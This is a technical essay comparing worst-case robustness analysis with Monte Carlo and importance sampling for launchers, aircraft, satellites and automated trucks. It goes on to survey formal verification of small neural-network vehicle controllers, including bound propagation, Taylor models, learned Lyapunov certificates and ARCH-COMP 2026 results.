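Recent work uses diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to represent several kinds of crash at once. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses much the same loop as the cross-entropy method. It generates disturbances, keeps the most dangerous and retrains the model on them. A diffusion model can represent distributions far more complicated than a single normal distribution, so it is less likely to find only one kind of crash.

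*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects such searches to importance sampling. Exponential tilting multiplies a probability density by $e$ raised to a danger score, then rescales it. In the Gaussian example, tilting the natural density with the score $4z$ gives the normal density centred on the likeliest crash. The paper shows that tilting makes failures more frequent if and only if they score higher than safe cases, so the method depends on a score that measures danger before a crash occurs.

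In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for automated trucks in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted its perceived position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the diffusion method produced nine in 300. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could physically have avoided five of the nine. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to find likely failures, caused collisions in about 95 per cent of its runs, but those collisions tended to follow one pattern and required errors that were much less likely.

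Warner and colleagues do not convert these results into a crash probability. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a crash, so by the rule of three the probability is at most about 0.15 per cent per cut-in under their error model. They designed that model as an upper limit on the sensor's errors instead of fitting it to a real sensor. To calculate how often the truck would crash on the road, an engineer would need to measure the sensor's actual errors and how often other drivers cut in.

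## What happens when both methods are applied to the same system?

Most direct comparisons of worst-case analysis and random sampling come from aerospace. Engineers cannot fly a rocket thousands of times, so they run Monte Carlo simulations with random values for thrust, mass, wind and other uncertain quantities, which takes a long time. Roos, Biannic and Evain, in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ*, put verification and validation at up to 80 per cent of the time the space industry spends developing attitude control, the system that points a satellite. Several research groups have therefore tried worst-case methods on the same vehicles, usually with a simplified linear model, and compared the results.

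### The Vega launcher and the Harrier

Vega, a light European launcher, is unstable in the atmosphere because the air pushes on it ahead of its centre of gravity. A small tilt grows unless the engine nozzle swivels to correct it. In *Structured Singular Value Analysis of the VEGA Launcher in Atmospheric Flight*, Simplício, Bennani and colleagues (2016) analysed the control software with data from the flight of 23 June 2015. They froze a linear model of the rocket at a series of instants and computed the structured singular value $\mu$ at each. A value above 1 means some permitted combination of parameters makes the control loop unstable.

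Sixty seconds into the flight, when the rocket is under high aerodynamic pressure, both the upper and lower bounds on $\mu$ rose above 1. The calculation also returned the combination of parameters responsible. Simplício and colleagues compared this combination with 10,000 random ones in the same model, and none weakened the control loop as much.

This does not quite show that Vega could lose control. When Simplício and colleagues rebuilt the model with the computed combination, the loop still had a gain margin of 2.1 decibels, above the 0.5 decibels that Vega requires for flight with off-nominal parameters. Its gain could have fallen by another 21 per cent before it became unstable. The researchers attribute the mismatch to numerical inaccuracy. The small complex terms they added to help the algorithm can also make $\mu$ look larger than it is.

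A test in Vega's full nonlinear simulator gave stronger evidence. With the computed parameters and the wind estimated from the real flight, the aerodynamic load went outside the rocket's safety envelope at around Mach 3. The recorded flight had stayed close to the simulation with nominal parameters.

Simplício and colleagues call $\mu$-analysis more computationally efficient than Monte Carlo simulation but give no run times. They found the bad combination in a single calculation, whereas industrial Monte Carlo campaigns easily reach tens of thousands of simulations. *An overview of the RFCS project V&V framework* (2015), an earlier study of Vega, reports that its worst-case searches took a fraction of the time of a Monte Carlo campaign.

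Simplício and colleagues also describe the worst cases as "extremely unlikely", and some may be impossible. The computed combination has high aerodynamic pressure and low thrust. A rocket with less thrust accelerates more slowly and so tends to meet lower pressure, but the two varied independently in the model. They list this correlation as a subject for further work.

Aircraft makers have traditionally checked every combination of the parameters' extreme values rather than random samples. Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, compared this practice with $\mu$-analysis on a research model of the Harrier jump jet. Five uncertain parameters give 32 combinations of extremes, but in three of the seven flight conditions the worst combination of values was not among them. In one of those three, the worst combination had the aircraft's inertia and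 centre of gravity near the middle of their ranges, so checking only the extremes overestimated the stability margin. Each additional parameter also doubles the number of combinations, and $\mu$-analysis was faster once the uncertainty block $\Delta$ had more than eight entries.

### A proved limit on a rocket's load

Biertümpfel and colleagues analysed a small launcher from 25 to 95 seconds after lift-off with the dissipation method for time-varying systems, which, unlike an analysis at one fixed instant, accounts for changes in the rocket's mass and speed. They proved that wind turbulence loads the linear model to at most 29.9 per cent of its structural limit. They then ran 1.35 million simulations of the nonlinear rocket, combining 1,350 sets of parameters with 1,000 random winds, and the highest load was 22.0 per cent. The proven bound is therefore 36 per cent higher than the highest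 simulated load.

Two further calculations show where the gap comes from:

| Rocket parameters | Load under the worst wind, linear model | Highest load under random winds, nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| Worst combination in the simulations | 29.2% | 22.0% |
| Any permitted combination | At most 29.9% | 22.0% (1,350 tried) |

The calculation is almost exact when the parameters are known, so the true worst case of the linear model lies between 29.2 and 29.9 per cent, and conservatism accounts for very little of the gap. Nearly all of it comes from the wind, because random gusts partly cancel, while every gust in the computed wind is timed to add to the load. When Biertümpfel and colleagues fed computed winds into the nonlinear simulator, the loads closely matched those of the linear model. The 1,000 random winds did not include one that raises the load by about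 a third.

The proof covers a set of winds that Biertümpfel and colleagues tuned until the worst of them resembled standard turbulence in strength and frequency. Random turbulence may fall outside that set, so the proof does not guarantee that the simulated loads will stay below the bound. All of them did, which is evidence that the set is large enough.

Computing the bound took 2 hours and 55 minutes on one computer. The simulations took about 15.5 days of computing, which four computers completed in 3 days and 22 hours. The paper also gives a time of 1.5 seconds per run, which would imply more than 23 days of computing. Both methods put the load far below the structural limit, so a tighter bound would not have changed the decision to fly.

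In a follow-up, Biertümpfel, Gkoutzos and colleagues, in *Integral Quadratic Constraint-Based Robustness Analysis of Launch Vehicles*, used the method to choose between two controllers. One keeps the rocket stable throughout, and the other tolerates a slow instability in the flight path in return for less drift. Each cell gives the bound first and the worst of 5,000 simulations second:

| Largest deviation | Stable controller | Low-drift controller |
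|---|---|---|
| Load (thousand pascal-degrees) | 460 / 180 | 260 / 100 |
| Pitch error | 1.9° / 0.8° | 5.1° / 1.9° |
| Drift speed | 18.2 / 9.9 m/s | 3.4 / 1.7 m/s |
| Drift | 410 / 328 m | 153 / 72 m |

The bounds are between 1.25 and 2.7 times the simulated values, but both methods rank the controllers the same way on all four measures. The bounds took 3 minutes to compute and the simulations took 2 hours and 10 minutes, which matters to a designer who wants to try many versions in a day.

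Biertümpfel and colleagues then allowed errors in the control loop of the low-drift design. They could prove a bound on the drift for gain errors of up to 2.8 decibels combined with phase errors of up to 18 degrees. At that level, the bound was 774 metres and the worst simulated drift was 136 metres. The simulated rocket first went out of control at 3.7 decibels and 24 degrees. Together, the two methods place the largest error this design can tolerate between those levels, as far as the linear model can be trusted.

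### Bounding the failure probability from both sides

None of these bounds includes a probability. *Probabilistic $\mu$-analysis*, which researchers proposed in the 1990s, adds one by dividing the space of parameters into boxes. For each box, the program tries to prove that every combination inside it is stable, or that every combination is unstable. If it can prove neither, it cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again. When the program stops, some boxes are still undecided, and the failure probability satisfies

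$$P(\text{proved unstable}) \;\le\; P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{proved unstable}) + P(\text{undecided})$$

Unlike the confidence interval of a Monte Carlo estimate, these limits hold with certainty for the given model and probability distribution.

Roos and colleagues illustrate the method with a weight on a damped spring:

$$\ddot x + (0.8 + b)\,\dot x + (1 + 2a)\,x = 0, \qquad -1 \le a, b \le 1$$

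The weight returns to rest only if the stiffness $1+2a$ and the damping $0.8+b$ are both positive, which means $a > -0.5$ and $b > -0.8$. As the permitted range grows from zero, instability first appears at $a = -0.5$. The system therefore tolerates half of the stated range, and the peak value of $\mu$ is 2.

That result is the same for every probability distribution, but the failure probability is not. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform, $a$ is safe with probability 0.75 and $b$ with probability 0.9, so

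$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - 0.75 \times 0.9 = 32.5\%$$

If both instead follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/3$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - 0.9344 \times 0.9931 \approx 7.2\%$$

Roos and colleagues report 92.79 per cent stable, 7.20 per cent unstable and 0.01 per cent undecided. They describe the parameters as uniformly distributed, but these figures match the normal distribution. They also write that ordinary $\mu$-analysis implicitly assumes uniform parameters, but the example shows that it assumes no distribution.

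Halving the boxes quickly narrows the bounds on the failure probability. With uniform parameters, halving the range of $a$ twice puts a cut exactly at $-0.5$, but no number of halvings puts one exactly at $b = -0.8$, so a thin strip around that line stays undecided. After four halvings of the range of $b$, the failure probability lies between 29.7 and 34.4 per cent, and after 13 the undecided strip has a probability below 0.01 per cent. The latest version of the program computes the published result in less than a second, compared with 20 minutes for an earlier tool. Monte Carlo simulation would need about 6.7 million runs to reach a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

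Larger models are harder to analyse, but the total number of parameters is an imperfect guide to the difficulty. Roos and colleagues classified all parameter combinations for a drive-by-wire vehicle with nine uncertain parameters in 3.9 seconds, and 99 per cent of the combinations for a hard-disk drive with 23 parameters in 19 seconds. For a missile with only four parameters, 8 per cent of the combinations were still undecided after 7 seconds, and reducing this to 2 per cent took nearly two minutes. They suggest that the difficulty depends on how many parameters strongly affect stability, because the program cuts the boxes along those parameters first.

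*Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) describes a later satellite study in which neither of two standard programs could compute an upper bound on $\mu$ for the whole parameter set. On a restricted range, probabilistic $\mu$-analysis took about 12 minutes to prove that each of three control loops had a probability below 0.5 per cent of missing its requirement. The algorithm could handle only one input and one output at a time.

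### A satellite that passed 100,000 tests

Roos and colleagues' main comparison uses a model of a satellite with sloshing fuel and flexible solar panels. The model has 17 uncertain parameters, each of which may differ from its nominal value by up to 11 per cent. The measure of harm is the energy gain from a disturbing torque to the pointing error. This gain is 0.0101 when all parameters are at their nominal values.

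| | 100,000 random samples | Search with $\mu$-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 1,300 s | 9 s |
| Largest gain found | 0.0111 | 0.0289 |
| Frequency of that gain | 0.5 rad/s | 2.35 rad/s |

An engineer who saw only the random samples would conclude that the uncertain parameters hardly matter. But $\mu$-analysis found a case in which a torque oscillating at 2.35 radians per second causes a pointing error about 15 times as large as in the worst random sample. The fuel and the panels have natural frequencies between 0.1 and 1 radian per second, so nothing in the design would have led an engineer to check that frequency.

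The $\mu$ search could also have missed the peak. Of its 100 starting frequencies, the one at 2.42 radians per second led to the peak, but the neighbouring ones at 2.07 and 2.83 led to the ordinary maximum near 0.5. The value 0.0289 is a lower bound on the worst case, as are the results of Kou's searches for the worst steering input.

Roos and colleagues then used probabilistic $\mu$-analysis to find out how likely the gain is to exceed 0.0101 at such a peak, looking only at frequencies between 2 and 3 radians per second. In about 100 seconds, the program proved that 99.999 per cent of the parameter combinations stay within this limit and left the remaining 0.001 per cent undecided. If the parameters are uniformly distributed, the probability of exceeding the limit is therefore at most 1 in 100,000. Even at that probability, 100,000 random samples would include no such case more than a third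 of the time.

Changing the probability distribution does not require a new analysis, because the program only has to add up the probabilities of the same boxes again:

| Distribution of each parameter | Upper bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform within ±11% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Normal, standard deviation 4.9%, same limits | 1 in 56 million |
| Normal, standard deviation 3.5%, same limits | 1 in 77 billion |

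All three figures depend on the assumption that the 17 parameters vary independently. If a common cause, such as temperature, changed several of them together, the peak could be much more likely.

### Is the worst case worth designing for?

The satellite illustrates the common objection that worst-case analysis can lead engineers to reject a good design because of an event that will never happen. If the parameters vary as little as in the last row of the table, redesigning the controller to remove the peak would waste effort. Roos and colleagues agree, but only if engineers know the parameters that well. Otherwise they recommend a better controller or better measurements.

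The importance of a rare defect also depends on how many vehicles are built. A defect that affects one set of parameters in 100,000 is unlikely to affect a satellite built only once, but it would affect about ten cars in a production run of a million. A worst-case search also gives engineers a specific case to simulate, even if its probability is unknown. They can then check whether the case is physically possible, since some may not be, such as the pairing of thrust and pressure on Vega.

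Worst-case analysis can also rank designs unfairly, as Zhao and colleagues objected. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) gives an example with two uncertain, normally distributed parameters. The first, $p$, describes how strongly the system tends to run away and has a mean of $-10$ and a standard deviation of 10. The second, $q$, describes how strongly the system responds to control and has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Controller A keeps the system stable if $p < 10$ and $p < 3q$, and controller B does so if $p < 2q$.

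The disturbance set lets each parameter differ from its mean by up to 17, so that $p$ is at most 7 and $q$ at least 3. Controller A is stable throughout this set, while controller B is unstable in one corner, near $p = 7$ and $q = 3$, which makes up 0.02 per cent of the set. A worst-case test therefore accepts A and rejects B. But the set leaves out 9 per cent of the probability, and A becomes unstable when $p$ exceeds 10, just beyond the set's edge. Over the whole distribution, A is unstable about once in 44 cases and B once in 4,900, so the controller that passed the test is 112 times as likely to be unstable. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the ratio is about 22,000.

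The worst-case ranking can be corrected by changing the shape of the set, which gives both parameters the same range although $p$ varies twice as much as $q$. If the engineer measures each parameter's range in standard deviations, A first fails at 2 and B at 2.5, and the worst-case ranking agrees with the probabilities. The same change corrects the ranking in the other example, where A fails at 2.5 and B at 4.25. This requires knowing how much each parameter varies, which is information about probability. The probabilities also depend on what happens outside the set. If a factory rejected every part outside the permitted range, A would never fail and B occasionally would.

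Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) propose in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* to replace the single margin with a curve that shows the share of stable cases for every size of the set. In their example, controller A has a larger margin than controller B (49.6 against 46.4). But when the parameters may differ from their central values by up to 100, A is stable in 56 per cent of the set and B in just over 75 per cent. Computing the curve takes relatively few extra simulations because a sample drawn for a large set can be reused for every smaller set that contains that sample. With two parameters and a tenfold range of sizes, the curve takes on average less than 5.6 times as many simulations as a single point.

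### Can a sample be trusted?

Sampling's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. ESA's *Enhanced probabilistic tools to improve verification and validation of space control systems* (2021) gives this as a reason for funding new methods. Tests that engineers choose by hand can miss rare failures too, as Ma and Peng's car with yaw control showed.

Defenders of sampling can answer that tests without a failure still limit how common the missed failures can be, and that importance sampling can find rare ones with far fewer runs. Sampling also works on the most detailed simulator available. The satellite model used for the $\mu$-analysis left out the limits on the reaction wheel that turns the satellite, and it treated the sloshing of the fuel as constant although it changes with the satellite's motion. The analysis therefore could not find a failure caused by either effect.

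Errors in the probability model also cause errors in an estimate from sampling. The spring's failure probability varied by a factor of 4.5 between two plausible distributions, and the bound for the satellite varied by a factor of nearly a million.

One remedy is to use a conservative distribution. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo for parameters that are equally likely to err in any direction and more likely to be near their nominal values than far from them. For such parameters, the true probability of stability is at least the lowest share of stable cases in any set no larger than the permitted size. For the spring, the uniform distribution gives the highest failure probability of all independent distributions that are symmetric about zero and never become denser away from it. An engineer who accepts those two conditions can state that the failure probability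 is at most 32.5 per cent without knowing the exact distribution.

*A unified framework for deterministic and probabilistic D-stability analysis* (2016) requires only a distribution's mean and a limit on its variance, and computes the highest failure probability that any such distribution allows. In one example, worst-case analysis could not rule out an abrupt change in the system's behaviour, but its probability was below 10 per cent for every distribution with the stated mean and a standard deviation below 0.15.

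The limit can be much higher when so little is known about the distribution. The failure probability can be as high as 41 per cent if the spring's two parameters are independent, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $1/3$, but their distributions can otherwise have any shape. It was 7.2 per cent for the normal distribution with almost the same spread.

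## Can the guarantees be extended to a neural network that controls a vehicle?

The guarantees can be extended to small networks. If a network reads a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and outputs a steering angle or an acceleration, several programs can now prove limits on what the vehicle will do. The proofs cover the closed loop of network and vehicle, but they become much harder as the network, the manoeuvre or the set of starting states grows. The networks in commercial driving software are far too large for such proofs.

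Each *neuron* in such a network adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the sum through an *activation function*. The ReLU activation returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, while tanh follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. The neurons of one layer supply the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the command to the vehicle. After training, the engineer knows every weight and therefore the whole formula, but the formula is hard to analyze because it has so many cases. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so 100 neurons have up to about $10^{30}$ combinations.

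### Bounding the output layer by layer

The most direct method, *bound propagation*, takes a box of possible inputs and computes limits on the network's output for all of them. Suppose a following car has a network with a single ReLU neuron. It sets the braking $b$ from the closing speed $c$ and from $e$, the number of metres by which the gap is too short:

$$b = \max(0, z), \qquad z = 0.5e + c$$

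Let $e$ be between $-2$ and 2 metres and $c$ between $-1$ and 3 metres per second. Then $z$ is between $-2$ and 4, and the braking $b$ is between 0 and 4 metres per second squared. If the lead car keeps its speed and the follower brakes for half a second, the new closing speed is $c' = c - 0.5b$. Treating $c$ and $b$ as independent gives a range of $-3$ to 3 for $c'$. The true range is only $-1$ to 2, because the neuron brakes hardest when the closing speed is high.

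Two straight lines preserve most of it. When $z$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $l=-2$, $u=4$ and $\alpha=1$, substituting these lines for the neuron gives

$$c' \le 0.5c - 0.25e \le 2, \qquad c' \ge \tfrac23 c - \tfrac16 e - \tfrac23 \ge -1.67$$

The upper limit is now exact and the lower one is off by 0.67.

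*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading program does this for whole networks. The program works backwards from the output through the layers, replacing each activation by its lines, until only the inputs remain. This takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training. The vehicle equations and the requirement can be part of the same formula, as $c'$ was above.

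If the limits are too loose, the program cuts the box into smaller ones. Cutting the example at $c=1$ leaves an upper half in which $z$ is never negative, so the neuron is always on and the result is exact. In the lower half, the limit improves from $-1.67$ to $-1.5$, and another cut at $c=0$ raises it to $-1.33$. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also searches for counterexamples, and it reports "unknown" if it runs out of time before proving or refuting the requirement. Cutting works best with few inputs, since halving the range of each of 12 inputs makes 4,096 boxes.

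### How the error grows from step to step

A manoeuvre consists of many such steps, and each starts from the limits computed for the last. Suppose a car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane and two ReLU neurons compute the correction:

$$u = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x), \qquad x' = x - 0.5u$$

Here $u$ always equals $x$, so the deviation halves at every step. A program that doesn't know this may compute something very different:

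| Method | Limit after 1 step | Limit after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 m | 0.001 m |
| Treating $x$ and $u$ as unrelated | 1.5 m | 58 m |
| Straight lines, $\alpha = 0$ | 1 m | 1 m |
| Straight lines, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.75 m | 0.06 m |
| Straight lines, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 m | 0.001 m |

The initial deviation is up to 1 metre in either direction. Every row except the exact one comes from a valid calculation, but the second row would suggest that the car leaves the road. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slope $\alpha$ separately for each neuron because it matters so much. With several state variables, good slopes are not enough, because drawing a new box around the states at every step makes the set grow, as it did for the car that swayed in its lane.

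### Enclosing the network and the vehicle together

A *Taylor model* avoids this by expressing the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. After fifty steps, the program can still match final positions to the starting positions they came from.

For a single tanh neuron with inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, a suitable Taylor model is

$$\tanh(x) \in x - \tfrac13 x^3 + [-0.004,\, 0.004]$$

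If a car's position $x$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and the car corrects it to $x' = x - 0.5\tanh(x)$, then $x'$ is within 0.002 of $0.5x + x^3/6$. This guarantees that $x'$ is at most 0.273, close to the true maximum of 0.269. Treating $x$ and the correction as unrelated would give a bound of 0.731.

The error intervals still grow. When two Taylor models with polynomials $p_1, p_2$ and error intervals $I_1, I_2$ are multiplied, the new error interval is

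$$\text{range}(p_1)\, I_2 + \text{range}(p_2)\, I_1 + I_1 I_2$$

If both polynomials have absolute values up to 10 and both errors are at most 0.01, the product has an error of up to about 0.2. Once the errors dominate, a Taylor model is no better than a box. Programs therefore use *shrink wrapping*, which replaces a Taylor model with a slightly larger set that has no error interval and can be tracked symbolically again.

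*Polynomial zonotopes* serve the same purpose. Unlike ordinary zonotopes, they allow powers and products of the generators' coefficients, so they can have curved edges. This suits the curved sets that a nonlinear vehicle and its network produce.

### Treating each neuron as an uncertain part

Control engineers can also ignore the exact shape of the activations and reuse the stability proofs for uncertain systems. The output of a tanh neuron lies between zero and its input, so it satisfies the same kind of sector inequality as a tyre. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write one inequality for each neuron. Let $v_i$ be the neuron's input, $w_i$ its output, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ the slopes of the two lines that enclose it. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ and multipliers $\lambda_i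 \ge 0$ such that, away from the target state,

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - \alpha_i v_i)(\beta_i v_i - w_i) < 0, \qquad V = x^\top P x$$

The sum is never negative for the real network, so $V$ decreases at every step and the vehicle returns to steady driving. For given slopes, the search for $P$ and the multipliers is convex. The proof holds over an unlimited time horizon, and it can include uncertain parts of the vehicle by describing them with integral quadratic constraints.

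The slopes decide whether the proof succeeds. Take a deviation that grows by 10 per cent per step unless a tanh neuron corrects it:

$$x' = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(x) = (1.1 - 0.5s)\,x, \qquad s = \frac{\tanh(x)}{x}$$

The deviation shrinks only if $s$ is above 0.2. The inequality with slopes 0 and 1 also allows smaller values of $s$, so it can't prove that the deviation shrinks. If the deviation stays below 4.9, $s$ is at least 0.204, which is enough to prove it. The limit of 4.9 is nearly the best possible, because deviations above 5 grow.

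In a larger network, the engineer has to find how large each neuron's input can become. Yin and colleagues assume limits for the first layer, use them to compute intervals for the later layers, and check that the vehicle never leaves the region in which the assumed limits hold. Wider limits cover more states but give looser bounds on the slopes, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several limits. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) combines intervals and quadratic constraints in the same way for processes that spread through space.

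Yin and colleagues applied their method to a network with two layers of 32 neurons that balances an inverted pendulum, and to a car's sideways motion with an uncertain steering actuator. Later work tries to lose less information about the activations. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (2025) changes the network by introducing activation functions that resemble the usual smooth curves but can be described by polynomial inequalities.

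### Certificates that are learned with the controller

The function $V$ in that proof is a *Lyapunov function*: it is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the vehicle moves. It doesn't have to be quadratic. An engineer can train a second network to serve as $V$ and then use bound propagation to check it. Li and colleagues give the condition for a box of states $B$ and a level $\rho$. Every state in $B$ must either have $V \ge \rho$ or lead to a next state that is still in $B$ and satisfies

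$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A vehicle that starts with $V < \rho$ then stays below that level forever. The check covers a single step, so no error accumulates over the manoeuvre.

The argument also covers disturbances. If they can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step, a vehicle at or below level $\rho$ moves to at most $\rho - \kappa\rho + \nu$, which does not exceed $\rho$ if $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. For example, if the controller removes 10 per cent of $V$ per step and disturbances add at most 0.05, a vehicle at or below level 0.5 stays at or below it.

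A *barrier function* $h$ can be used to prove that a vehicle avoids danger without proving that it settles into steady motion. The function is positive in safe states, and the condition $\dot h \ge -a h$, with a positive constant $a$, limits its rate of fall to $ah$, which shrinks to zero as $h$ does. In the car-following game, the margin $d - c^2/8$ can serve as $h$ for a network that brakes at the full 8 metres per second squared whenever the margin reaches zero. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a related argument to prove that a car following certain rules in a single lane never collides, however long the trip. Its checks of trained highway controllers found numerous counterexamples.

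Random training data rarely include the few states where a certificate fails. Engineers therefore search for violations and add them to the data, or they train the network to improve the proved bound. According to Li and colleagues, training on the bound made a model of a two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster to verify. If the final check covers every relevant state, a badly trained certificate will fail it rather than produce a false proof.

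*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measures how much the choice of method matters for an eight-neuron controller that balances a pendulum with a motor barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

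| Method | With a disturbing torque | With a motor error of up to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.16 in 2 seconds | 0.80 in 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller | 8.2 in 9 minutes | 6.0 in 21 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, certificate retrained | 10.8 in 36 minutes | 7.1 in 106 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, both retrained | 12.5 in 32 minutes | 8.1 in 115 minutes |

With a disturbing torque, changing only the method of proof makes the certified region 51 times as large. The new certificate is hardly conservative, since a search for violations gave the same area, 8.2. Quadratic constraints still give a useful first answer in seconds, and Junnarkar and colleagues used them to construct the initial controller.

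The certified bound on the energy gain from the torque to the pendulum's angle and speed is weak. It is 100, which for a constant torque at the permitted limit of 0.075 newton metres allows a typical deviation of 7.5 radians, more than a full turn. The useful guarantee is that the pendulum never leaves the certified region. Junnarkar and colleagues also weaken the result by restricting the final check to a box, which they find by sampling the region and adding a small margin. If the samples miss a corner of the region, the check does not cover it.

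### What the programs can prove in 2026

Every year, developers of these programs run them on shared problems in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural network controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the vehicle with bound propagation for the network. The fourth program, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes.

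| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four prove it in 0.12 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car drives to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | Three prove it in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | All four in 2 to 33 s |
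| Quadrotor climbs and hovers | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docks | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No proof |

In the cruise-control task, a car at 30 metres per second follows another that is 79 to 100 metres ahead and slightly faster. The lead car then slows at about 2 metres per second squared. The network has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at 30 metres per second.

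This is an easy requirement. Under the benchmark's equations, a follower that ignored the lead car and held its speed would be 67 metres behind after five seconds. The proof therefore mainly shows that the network doesn't accelerate too much. It also covers only one way for the lead driver to brake, and it ends while the lead car is still moving at about 23 metres per second. The proof would be much more useful if it covered every lead driver who brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared and continued until both cars had stopped.

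The robot results show that training can matter more than network size. Both networks have the same layout, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it 180 times faster than the other. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took far longer than CORA, which used curved sets. JuliaReach completed a proof only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each direction.

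The programs also find real failures. In one task, networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. For one initial rate of descent, the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations but come too close if the pilot picks the most harmful one. Details of the model can also change the result. The program immrax, which lets the network act continuously instead of at fixed intervals, found a violation in a pendulum task that the other three programs proved safe.

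The competition reused all 12 tasks from 2025, and the four programs solved essentially the same ones. JuliaReach became faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14. The docking task is still unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear speed limit rather than to the network.

### Controllers that optimise while driving

Many controllers plan the next few moments by minimising an objective function, and repeat this several times a second, instead of storing their response in a network. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) verifies controllers that do the minimisation by gradient descent, improving the plan in a fixed number of small steps. The paper treats each step as the motion of a second, digital system whose state is the planned sequence of commands, and encloses both systems in Taylor models.

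This makes the problem much longer and larger. For a planar quadcopter with six state variables, the plan adds eight more, and five seconds of flight require 250 gradient steps. For a pole balancing on a cart, the numerator of the formula for a single slope has more than 31,000 terms. Le and colleagues slow the growth of errors by shrink wrapping the physical and digital states separately.

The quadcopter proof took 71 minutes on one processor core and the cart proof took 5.4 hours. Each covers only a tiny set of starting states. The quadcopter starts at rest inside a square 0.02 millimetres wide, so covering one square centimetre with such squares would take 250,000 proofs, or about 34 years on that core. An engineer can instead train a network to imitate the optimiser and verify the network, as the designers of the cruise-control and simple-car tasks did.

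### How far this is from driving software

As of late 2026, proofs over a fixed period are practical for systems with about 4 to 12 state variables, networks of a few hundred neurons and periods of five to ten seconds. None of the ARCH-COMP networks has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Learned certificates remove the time limit, but the pendulum example has only four state variables, two of them inside the controller.

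The cruise-control network has fewer than 2,000 adjustable weights. An experimental steering network that Nvidia described in 2016 had about 250,000, and the networks in current driverless cars are much larger. Bound propagation can handle far larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop. A city street also adds state variables. Ten other road users with four variables each would add 40, and the proof would have to allow for everything those road users might do.

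### A racing car outside its model

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of the limits of verification programs and the practical value of their proofs. It used a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through corridors with right-angled turns. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. The network turns these distances into a steering angle, while the throttle stays constant and the car reaches about 2.4 metres per second.

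Researchers used a program called Verisig to try to prove that a car controlled by a neural network would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. Verisig had to cut the strip into pieces of 2 to 5 millimetres. The car's real sensor has 1,081 rays, but the researchers tested networks that used only 21, 41 or 61. Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays, each in roughly two to five days of processor time. With 41 rays, it did not finish two of the 100 pieces within 24 hours, and with 61 rays it failed.

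The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent on the geometry of the LiDAR. Near a corner, a small uncertainty in the car's position means a ray could hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities.

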